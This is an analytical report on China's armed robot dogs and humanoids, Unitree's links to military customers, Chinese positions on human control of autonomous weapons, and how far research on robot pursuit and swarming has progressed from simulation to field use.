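A robot that drew wide notice in 2026 may have been less of a weapon than it seemed. In April, state television showed a unit in Tibet using a robot with a sound device on its back. Younten describes the device as an acoustic weapon for driving hidden enemies into the open, and Chinese internet users had nicknamed it a "directional sonic weapon". However, the Chinese headline that Younten cites puts a question mark after that phrase, then describes a wolf on wheeled legs with a huge loudspeaker, playing the charge call to the soldiers. A loud enough speaker can disorient people, but the headline describes a signal to friendly troops.

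The same month, the state broadcaster CGTN published footage of an assault on a mock town, with drones, robot dogs and wheeled vehicles moving ahead of the infantry. It reached a much larger foreign audience in July, when a blogger reposted it as proof that robots now lead Chinese assaults. Matusiak (2026), who checked the clip for the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, traced it to April. He points out that the video doesn't show how autonomous the robots are, and that no public source confirms that they choose targets or decide to fire. The PLA's official website, China Military Online, released similar footage in August under the title *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026).

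The AS2-W, one of Unitree's newer robots, has wheels at the ends of its legs. An armed version appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia a few weeks before the AS2-W's launch, according to *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026). Foreign media also call this robot a wolf, so the name no longer shows that a robot comes from the state arms industry.

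In October, the company Kestrel Defense posted a video of a robot dog walking out of an infantry fighting vehicle. The video doesn't show whether the robot moved autonomously or a soldier steered it by radio. Seledtsov treats this as an autonomous landing because soldiers previously had to lift the robots out. In 2022, Kestrel had shown a quadcopter carrying a folded, armed robot dog that unfolded itself after landing.

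The next Zhuhai show opens on 7 December. CGTN's *China's 'robotic wolves' rehearse ahead of Airshow China* (2026) reports that robot wolves rehearsed for it in late November and can operate in "modular formations". On 3 December, state television showed a human-sized robot from Norinco with three wolves, including a compact new model for placing explosives. *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (Noude, 2026) reports that the humanoid crawled, set down a dummy demolition charge and guided the wolves.

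The humanoid "guided" the wolves behind it by dropping to one knee and signalling that the way was clear. As Matusiak notes in a second article, the scene doesn't show that the robot had assessed the route or made a decision. The wolves may have responded to a message over the radio network that links the machines, or to operators off camera. In another scene, a reporter put on a control device and the humanoid copied her movements in real time.

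Wang Xiaosen, speaking for Norinco, claimed that the humanoid's sensors allow it to patrol autonomously. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Global Times that it still needs an operator to get around obstacles. If so, it could patrol by itself only along a clear route. Park (2026), writing for the South Korean outlet iNews24, reports that it is not known whether any combat unit has the humanoid.

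### Unitree and the other suppliers

Unitree says it makes civilian robots. In 2022, it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics companies in a public pledge "not to weaponize our robots or enable others to do so". The signatories also promised to review, when possible, how customers intended to use their robots. After the Cambodian exercise, Unitree denied supplying the PLA, according to a Financial Times report cited by ThePrint (2024). In August 2025, it said that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*.

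That explanation is plausible, because anyone can buy the robots. A Go2 costs about $1,600, and Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Martina reports that US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 in September 2023 and fired it remotely, but that doesn't make Unitree a supplier to the Marines. A Unitree logo in a PLA video, like the one on a Go2 in an April 2025 film called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", identifies the manufacturer but not who sold the robot to the army.

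The promise not to enable others is harder to reconcile with Unitree's customer list. Kharon found in procurement records that at least eight of Unitree's university customers had licences for classified defence work. They include Harbin Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, two of the Seven Sons. Another customer, North University of China, said in December 2022 documents that it was buying Unitree products for "weapon science and technology". The records don't show whether Unitree knew of this purpose, but the university's reputation for weapons research was a fairly clear sign of it. In July 2025, a vocational college in Chongqing showed two Unitree dogs, one armed with a rifle and one with a rocket launcher, in a demonstration that students and teachers had developed with a military training team.

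Some accounts claim a more direct link between Unitree and the PLA than the evidence supports. Younten writes that Unitree "confirmed" supplying PLA formations through universities, and cites Kharon, but Kharon reports no such confirmation. Kharon found that Unitree had denied military sales and did not answer Kharon's questions, and that it was still unclear how the PLA had acquired the dogs. Kharon also quotes Austin Wang, a RAND Corporation researcher, who says that Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 would prevent the company from disclosing military uses even if it knew about them. Unitree's silence since then is therefore little evidence either way.

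In June 2026, the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies and called it a contributor to China's defence industry. A month later, the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of future foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. Martina also found that Unitree's best-selling dogs rely on leg designs that the US Army helped fund and the developers published openly. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, cited that research in his 2016 master's thesis and listed defence among the possible uses of his own research.

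Singleton and colleagues name other Chinese developers of four-legged robots with military uses, including Qiteng Robotics, Yunshenchu and Shenhao Technology. They also say that Tencent's robotics laboratory works on pursuit-evasion and on learning for swarms, which is the closest link in their memo between a robotics company and the research on chasing targets. They describe Tencent's work as applicable to the PLA's needs but cite no military contract for it.

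### What the robot does and what the operator does

A robot dog has to balance before it can do anything else. A typical model has three motors in each leg. Sensors measure the angle of every joint and the tilt of the body, and a computer adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second. If a foot slips, the robot places the next one differently without waiting for a command. Unitree built on research that removed the heavy central gearboxes and put motors in the legs, which made it easier for a robot to sense the ground and respond to it.

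Walking is also automatic. The operator pushes a joystick forward, and the software calculates when to lift each foot and where to put it. No person could control twelve motors by hand quickly enough, so every robot dog has this much autonomy, even one that a soldier steers all the time.

The robot avoids obstacles by measuring the distances to nearby surfaces with LiDAR or cameras and mapping them. It can then stop at a wall or walk around it. With route planning, an operator can pick a destination instead of steering, and the software looks for a path. Chinese television said the 15-kilogram dog in Cambodia had both functions. Singleton and colleagues report that PLA marines say LiDAR lets the wolves cross minefields and rubble. LiDAR can help a wolf step around debris, but it can't detect buried mines.

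Some commercial robot dogs can follow a person who carries a transmitter, so a soldier could bring a supply robot along without steering it. Chasing an enemy is much harder, because the enemy has no transmitter, may hide, and will try to get away.

The operator first chooses where the robot goes and why. In a drill like the one in Cambodia, a soldier might send the dog through the door, look at the room on a screen, turn the robot toward a target and press a button to fire. The dog would keep its footing on the debris by itself. ThePrint notes that soldiers in the Chinese video use a remote device. Norinco also offers a remote-control system for its Fuxi humanoid, according to Baptista's September 2026 Reuters report on China's military humanoids. Many roboticists consider independent decision-making the biggest difficulty with humanoids, and remote control avoids it.

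Target recognition makes the division between operator and machine unclear. According to one Chinese account, which Singleton and colleagues take from a YouTube video, a wolf within about 150 metres of enemy positions can quickly detect and track targets and be ready to engage them. If that is true, the software could outline a figure on the operator's screen and keep the rifle pointed at it, so that the operator would only have to approve the shot. A person would still make the decision, but with less time and less information than someone who had found the target themselves.

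According to the same memo, the PLA currently keeps the wolves "man-in-the-loop", and Wang Rui, a marine brigade commander, has said publicly that lethal force needs human approval. Singleton and colleagues cite a May 2024 article for Wang's statement, and its title is about soldiers training against small drones. The article came out months before the wolves appeared at Zhuhai, so Wang may not have been talking about them.

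They also describe a Chinese concept in which commanders set the goals and limits and machines carry out the operation, even reassigning units as losses mount. The operator would control much less than with a joystick. Judging by its title, the article they cite for this concept is about foreign militaries, so it may describe what Chinese officers think others are doing. Younten, drawing on a RAND study, finds that the PLA's own approach to combining soldiers with robots emphasises supporting human-controlled units over autonomy.

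The PLA might still want more autonomy because an operator who loses the radio signal can't steer, see or fire. The wolves depend on wireless links and satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam. Singleton and colleagues report that Chinese developers are experimenting with more autonomous modes. Matusiak mentions fibre-optic cable as one of the connections for the Norinco humanoid's network. Such a cable resists jamming but can snag or break.

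### Tenders for robots that work together

In November 2024, the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would use AI to look for threats as a group and to remove explosives. Reuters, which found the tender, could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it. The tender is the clearest sign that the military wants robot dogs that work together, not just several dogs with one operator each. Reuters does not list chasing or surrounding people among the dogs' tasks.

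Robot dogs scouting in a group would need some of the methods from the search phase of a pursuit, but they would not need to follow a moving person. Clearing explosives needs even less coordination, since the robots can work through a list of locations one by one.

Singleton and colleagues say that public tenders also show Chinese military institutions and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, seeking robot-dog support services through companies including Unitree. They cite the Reuters investigation, but the version in the Taipei Times doesn't report any such request to Unitree. It reports only that armed Unitree dogs had appeared in drills and that the company did not respond to questions about work for the PLA.

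The Chinese military has tried to buy Nvidia chips for AI servers and a robot dog, according to documents described in a Business Insider report that Younten cites. Younten worries that such a dog could decide by itself whether a person is an enemy. A powerful chip would make that easier, but a robot also needs computing power to build maps, recognise obstacles and compress video, so trying to buy one doesn't by itself show what it would be used for.

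Military researchers have also planned for mixed groups of robots. In an August 2025 paper, a team at a test centre of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault on an occupied building with six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles. The robots would split into two teams and clear the building room by room alongside soldiers. According to Baptista, the researchers assumed equipment that might exist in five to ten years. They did not specify the robots' weapons, the rules for opening fire, or what the robots should do when they met civilians.

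### China's position on human control

China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control, and Reuters had earlier noted similar public commitments by Chinese defence leaders. "Human control" can mean that a soldier aims and fires, that a soldier approves targets that software has found, or only that a commander sets the mission and can call it off.

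A July 2025 article in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, seems to favour the second meaning, at least for humanoids. It discussed how robots might receive permission to fire on a living target that a human had verified. Baptista doesn't report how much time could pass between the verification and the shot, which matters because a soldier may surrender or be wounded in that time. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may not reliably recognise a surrender, because surrender can depend on context and intent.

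In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China divided such weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It defined an unacceptable weapon by five features: it is lethal, it carries out its whole task without human intervention, it cannot be stopped once it has started, it kills regardless of the circumstances or the target, and it can learn by itself in ways that go beyond what people expect. China had proposed the same five features in 2018, when it also supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

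An armed robot wolf has the first of the five features and, as far as the footage and official descriptions show, none of the others. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, even a future wolf that found and shot people by itself would fall outside the category, as long as its operator could switch it off.

Critics read the definition that way and consider it too narrow to restrict anything a military would want, since commanders have little use for a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks at random. In 2018, Kania, whose study of Chinese AI weapons was cited earlier, described China's stance as "strategic ambiguity," meaning that China could support a ban in public while its military continued to develop autonomous systems.

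The Chinese paper partly answers this. It presents the five features as a list that others could add to, and it also sets conditions for acceptable weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with international humanitarian law. On that reading, an off switch alone would not make a robot wolf that chose its own targets permissible. But the paper doesn't specify how closely a person must supervise each attack, and the critics want a rule that does.

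China and India have both sent robot dogs to their disputed border, but they have no known agreement about them. Their October 2024 deal on border patrols has no provisions on robots or autonomous systems, according to Younten.

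## How far has the work gone beyond simulation?

A method for coordinating robots usually goes through five stages from invention to regular military service. Its inventors first score it on test functions, which are formulas whose best answers they already know. Then they try it on a simulated mission, such as planning a drone's route. Next they test it on real robots in a laboratory, where they control the floor, the lighting and the target. In a field exercise, soldiers use the equipment outdoors in conditions that resemble combat. Finally, in regular service, ordinary units own the equipment, train with it and maintain it.

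The coyote algorithms have reached the second stage. The Beijing Institute of Technology has tested its planner on 30 test functions and some simulated drone routes, and the naval academy has used its hybrid algorithm to organise simulated networks of loitering munitions. No flight test of either is known.

Most methods for pursuit by ground vehicles are also at the second stage, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge in their review from an army university. A few have reached the third, including the ambush planner that Chen and colleagues ran on wheeled robots.

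Younten's list of exercises and the training footage that Singleton and colleagues collected place the robot dogs at the fourth stage. They may have reached the fifth. Singleton and colleagues cite a December 2022 headline in a Chinese defence magazine announcing that four-legged robots had joined the PLA's equipment, but a headline is thin evidence for regular service. Either placement applies to walking machines that a person steers or supervises, and there is no mention of pursuit software in the accounts of the exercises.

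### What the army review concedes

Xu and colleagues write that research on pursuit by unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) takes place mainly in simulation. They say most algorithms deal with simple targets, although the real difficulty is an intelligent target that tries to escape. They also find too little work on sudden events or on three-dimensional surroundings, such as buildings, mountains and water.

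The review's tables compare 27 methods and list a limitation for nearly all of them. For three, the limitation is that the researchers worked only in theory or simulation and did not consider real vehicles or conditions. The tables don't record which of the others ran on hardware, so the true number may be higher. Some of the other limitations would matter with real vehicles. One method doesn't account for limits on communication, another for collisions between the pursuers, and a third for the effect of terrain on radio.

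Xu and colleagues also doubt that sensors on the vehicles will be enough as groups grow and surroundings become more complex. They recommend that the vehicles cooperate with drones and roadside equipment. Drones could accompany an army anywhere, but roadside equipment would be more useful to police in a Chinese city than to troops on enemy ground.

### Tencent's game of tag

The best-documented chase between real robot dogs comes from Tencent Robotics X, a Shenzhen laboratory owned by the Chinese internet company Tencent. In *Lifelike Agility and Play in Quadrupedal Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe how they trained two robots to play tag. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2024. The laboratory built the 14-kilogram robots itself.

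The game takes place in a square 4.5 metres on a side, with hurdles and a low bar to crawl under. One robot chases the other and wins as soon as it comes within 0.6 metres. If the evader gets within 0.3 metres of a flag, the robots swap roles and the flag reappears somewhere else.

The researchers trained three stacked neural networks. The lowest controls the legs and learned by imitating a Labrador retriever. A trainer led the dog through walking, running, jumping and sitting while motion-capture cameras recorded about half an hour of movement, plus nine minutes on stairs. The middle network learned to cross obstacles while following a command for direction and speed. The top network learned to issue those commands in the game. It gained one point for a win and lost one for a defeat, with no intermediate rewards, and practised against earlier versions of itself for about 40 hours.

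Movement data from a real dog, a Labrador that wasn't hunting, shaped how a Chinese robot dog moved in a chase. The tactics came from the game. Han and colleagues noticed that the chaser gave up when it could no longer reach the evader before the evader reached the flag, then wandered about until a new flag appeared. They call this lifelike, but it also makes sense under the rules, because a chaser that follows too closely will be near its pursuer when the roles swap. Just before a catch, the chaser often pounced.

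On the real robots, the top network chose only the direction. The researchers fixed the speed at 0.5 metres per second, the lowest in the training range, because anything faster would have been unsafe in the small space. Motion capture supplied the terrain data. In a separate demonstration, a depth camera on the robot's head replaced motion capture for crossing obstacles.

One of the researchers also played against the trained robot by steering a second robot with a joystick. The second robot used a conventional walking program and could move faster, at up to 0.8 metres per second, but it lost both games. This is weak evidence, since an evenly matched player would win both games a quarter of the time. The researchers attribute the result partly to the conventional program, which can't make sharp turns or pounce as a person on foot can.

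Pursuing a person in the open would differ from Tencent's game in more than speed. The game has one chaser, so it doesn't test cooperation. Walls stop the evader from leaving, and the flag gives it a reason to come back toward danger. A soldier who runs from a robot can keep going, hide or shoot. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, add that Tencent's team froze the networks that control movement before the game began. In the game, the robots therefore learned where to go but not new ways of running.

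### Robot teams in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have used several robot dogs together. In *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025), two Unitree dogs with wheeled feet herd a smaller robot, the "sheep", in an 8-by-5-metre room with eight motion-capture cameras. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) describes robot dogs that play football on indoor and outdoor pitches, against each other and against people. The robots learned to pass, intercept and change roles. They work out their own positions without a central system, which is closer to what a battlefield would require, but a football pitch has known dimensions and no hidden opponents.

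The closest work to a pack hunt by robot dogs is *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, July 2026), in which three robot dogs pursued two others that moved twice as fast. The researchers work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Sun Yat-sen University and other institutions, including several abroad. They mainly study teams whose members change. They train each pursuer with many different partners, focusing on the ones that cooperate badly, so that it can cope when an unfamiliar robot joins or a teammate drops out, which an army that expects to lose robots would also want its robots to do.

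With changing teams of robot dogs, the method had a capture rate of 57% and a collision rate of 40% on a familiar layout. On new layouts with more obstacles, which offer more corners for trapping a target, the rates were 63% and 33%. Small drones using the same method did better, with a capture rate of about 85% and a collision rate of 14% on the new layouts. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of walking and the tighter space. They report that the software also worked on real robot dogs without further training, but give no separate success rate for the physical runs, so these percentages may come from simulation.

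The physical arenas were small and the robots slow:

| Study | Pursuers and targets | Arena | Pursuer speed | Capture distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 1 robot dog, 1 robot dog | 4.5 × 4.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.6 m |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 wheeled robots, 1 wheeled robot | 5 × 5 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.4 m |
| Li and colleagues | 3 robot dogs, 2 robot dogs | 6 × 8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.65 m |

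Even the fastest of these pursuers moved at about a third of walking pace. Li and colleagues limited each run to 100 seconds, in which a pursuer could cover at most 30 metres. Fifty motion-capture cameras tracked every robot in their arena and sent the positions to a central computer.

Outdoor tests can still rely on motion-capture cameras. In *Continual Quadruped Robots Coordination via Semantic Skill Discovery* (2026), teams of up to four Unitree Go2 robots moved objects around an outdoor area 8 metres square, surrounded by 24 of these cameras. In *Cooperative Circumnavigation for Multi-Quadrotor Systems via Onboard Sensing* (2025), three drones instead used their own sensors to form a triangle around a moving robot dog, which an operator steered by remote control. They kept it surrounded even where obstacles blocked the view. When the researchers simulated the failure of one drone, the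 other two moved to opposite sides of the dog. The researchers had no precise outdoor positioning system, so the test shows that the method can work outside but not how accurately.

Wheeled or similar robots have also enclosed real targets. *Versatile Distributed Maneuvering with Generalized Formations using Guiding Vector Fields* (2025) reports an experiment in which mobile robots exchanged data only with their neighbours and surrounded a target without advance information about its movement. Its simulations used up to 82 robots.

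The teams in the table come from universities and companies, and none lists a PLA institution. That is weak evidence that the PLA hasn't tried a physical chase. Its engineers could have run one without publishing the results, or published them in a Chinese journal that few outsiders read.

### The gap between simulation and reality

A method usually performs worse on a real machine than in simulation, a loss engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, a motor may respond late, or a sensor reading may contain errors.

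Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, provide a rare measurement of how drone speeds in a chase differ between simulation and real flight. They trained two drones in simulation, one to pursue and one to evade, then flew them in an arena 6 metres square and 2 metres high. For each run, they calculated the speed that a drone stayed below 95% of the time. The pursuer's average fell from 2.23 metres per second in simulation to 2.01 in flight, or about 10%. The evader's fell from 4.19 to 3.53, or about 16%. A gap of this size would not ruin a chase, but it was measured indoors, with the drones' positions updated 200 times a second.

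Engineers reduce the gap between simulation and reality by making the simulation less predictable. In the herding study's box-pushing task, the researchers varied the starting positions and the friction between the box and the floor, and added sensor errors and small command delays. A robot that has learned to cope with many slightly different floors has a better chance on a real one, but this training prepares it only for the kinds of differences the engineers included.

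Learning can make the problem worse by rewarding tricks that work only in the simulator. With US Air Force funding, Hogg and colleagues at Loyola University Chicago trained two simulated Unitree humanoids to play tag. The software learned to lunge, dodge and dive, but it also produced some odd movements. Hogg and colleagues suspect that some of these exploit how the simulator calculates contact with the ground.

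The researchers trained the software against earlier versions of itself, choosing harder opponents more often. A version that the software beats with probability p gets a weight of (1 − p)², so one it beats half the time (weight 0.25) is chosen 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time (weight 0.01). The pursuer still learned much faster than the evader, and the researchers had to give the software extra practice at escaping. An easy win for a simulated pursuer may therefore reflect a badly trained evader.

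Hogg and colleagues haven't tried their software on real robots. They expect trouble from collisions at speed, wear from repeated falls, errors in simulated friction, and the need to locate the opponent with the robot's own sensors.

### From the arena to the battlefield

These experiments did not test jamming. In the arena used by Li and colleagues, a central computer sent each dog a new position ten times a second, with a delay of no more than 10 milliseconds. A person sprinting at 6 metres per second covers 0.6 metres between commands, nearly the whole capture distance. If a jammer cut the link for two seconds, the person would run 12 metres before the dogs received another command.

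Robots that make decisions on board depend less on a communications link. Each drone in *AgilePE* chooses its movements with an onboard computer, though it still gets position data from cameras in the room. Singleton and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the PLA's robot wolves would cope with severe jamming. The article they cite for Chinese work on more autonomous modes dates from February 2018, more than six years before the wolves appeared at Zhuhai.

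A pursuer can also lose sight of its target. Tang and colleagues measured how often the evader stayed within a zone in front of the pursuer that was 60 degrees wide and 3 metres deep. The evader learned to leave this zone by swinging from side to side or by reversing and slipping behind the pursuer. A target in the middle of a 60-degree view has to move about 1.7 metres sideways to leave it from 3 metres away, but only about 0.6 metres from 1 metre away, so a pursuer is most likely to lose a nimble target just before the catch.

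Chen and colleagues simulated a pursuit in which each pursuer could see only 5 metres and the group switched to a search mode when nobody could detect the target. One pursuer found the target after 5 seconds, the group lost it, and another pursuer found it again at 26.5 seconds. They captured it at 31 seconds. But walls enclosed the search area. In open country, a person jogging at 3 metres per second could be anywhere within a circle of about 2,800 square metres 10 seconds after being lost from view.

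Better sensors would help. According to Inbox.lv, Duan Haibin told a conference in Beijing in July 2025 that Chinese researchers were trying to copy the eyes of eagles and fruit flies for drones. Singleton and colleagues note that smoke, fog and lasers can still blind cameras and LiDAR.

The chase experiments don't test whether software can tell combatants from civilians, because the target robot is specified from the start. On a street, the software would have to make that distinction, and even a small error rate would produce many false identifications when most people there are civilians. If a program flagged 95% of combatants and 5% of civilians, then among 10 combatants and 190 civilians it would flag an average of 9.5 of each, so half of the people it flagged would be civilians. These rates are invented because the chase studies report no measured ones.

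Robot dogs have made the most progress on rough ground. Tencent's robot climbed stairs with steps of 13 to 18 centimetres, jumped hurdles of up to 15 centimetres and ran over blocks of up to 25 centimetres. In ten trials at each of several heights and speeds, its success rates remained high. But crossing an obstacle is easier than planning a group chase across a landscape full of them. The dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues walked on foam mats. On a hillside, the circles that show where a target can escape would be distorted, because a robot that slows down uphill has a speed that depends on its direction.

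Battery life would limit a patrol, though it hardly affects experiments that last a minute or two. The wolves have a published range of about 10 kilometres, so one that has to walk back can go no farther than about 5 kilometres from its base, and probably less if it runs or carries a weapon. Singleton and colleagues say that Chinese sources give few details about charging, and point out that losing one charging vehicle could put a whole pack out of action. If charging took as long as walking, the PLA would need two wolves to keep one on duty.

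A robot that catches up with an armed person also has to survive the encounter. According to Chinese reports, even light weapons can disable UGVs, and a robot that must come within 0.6 metres of its target would be easy to hit.

### What patents, contracts and footage can prove

Examiners can grant a patent for a new method that nobody has built, so even a granted patent, like Beihang's for the hawk-and-dove method, is not evidence of a working system. The 930 swarm patent applications since 2022 therefore show how actively Chinese defence institutions work on the subject, but not what stage the work has reached.

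Purchasing records provide better evidence of what the military wants. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, Bresnick and two colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, studied thousands of PLA requests from the past three years. The requests included robot dogs, humanoids, drone swarms, tools for faking videos and software for satellite warfare. Many had short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA is buying cheap trials to find out what works. Such a request may lead to a single prototype.

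A contract award is stronger evidence than a request, because the buyer has chosen a supplier. CSET has also published a study of 2,857 award notices for AI-related defence contracts from January 2023 to December 2024, or about 119 a month. The total covers military AI of every kind, and an award doesn't show that the supplier delivered or that the product worked. Public notices also leave out secret purchases, so readers could underestimate the most advanced projects and overestimate the importance of routine ones.

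Unlike documents, footage can prove that a machine exists, that soldiers have handled it, and that it performed a certain movement at least once. It rarely shows who controlled the machine or how many attempts failed before the successful one.

Documented field tests can reveal much more than televised drills. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm system developed for OFFSET, an American programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its developers tested it at five urban training ranges over four years, with an experiment about every six months. An early experiment exposed a flaw in the radio network that limited the size of the swarm. The developers changed the design and later tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. Chinese television doesn't report failures like that, so viewers can't tell whether a drill was a test or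 a performance.

### How far the experts disagree

According to Inbox.lv, Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Journal that the main challenge was getting swarm algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat. Experiments with ground robots also support his point, since the best of them work in small rooms full of cameras.

Bresnick and his co-authors draw a similar distinction between developing autonomous drones and using them effectively on a contested battlefield, citing the war in Ukraine. They add that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data it would need to train military AI, including classified images of weapons and recordings of radar signals. But they think quick, cheap experiments will help the PLA learn even if individual systems fail.

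Singleton and colleagues write that the robot wolves "are not propaganda props", which appears to contradict Bradley and Bresnick. The claim is right about the machines, since troops in several parts of China have trained with robot dogs. Bradley and Bresnick don't deny this, because their doubts are about software and combat.

The memo is less convincing on autonomy. It says wolf packs rely on decentralised control, like swarms of drones and boats, but for this it cites a July 2023 article with a headline about 56 unmanned boats. Its account of wolves mapping terrain ahead of troops in "field trials" cites an earlier article by one of the memo's authors about footage on state television. Singleton and colleagues themselves find that Chinese military writing offers little on how people would keep control of autonomous systems when communications fail.

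Putting pursuit software on a robot dog might be the easy part. In the outdoor experiment with Unitree Go2s, the researchers' program sent each robot a speed and a turning rate ten times a second, and Unitree's software moved the legs. The Go2 is one of the models that have appeared with Chinese troops. A competent team could probably make several Go2s chase a target whose position the team already knew. Getting the robots to find a target without a ring of cameras, and to keep track of it while it hides or an enemy jams the radio, would take much longer.
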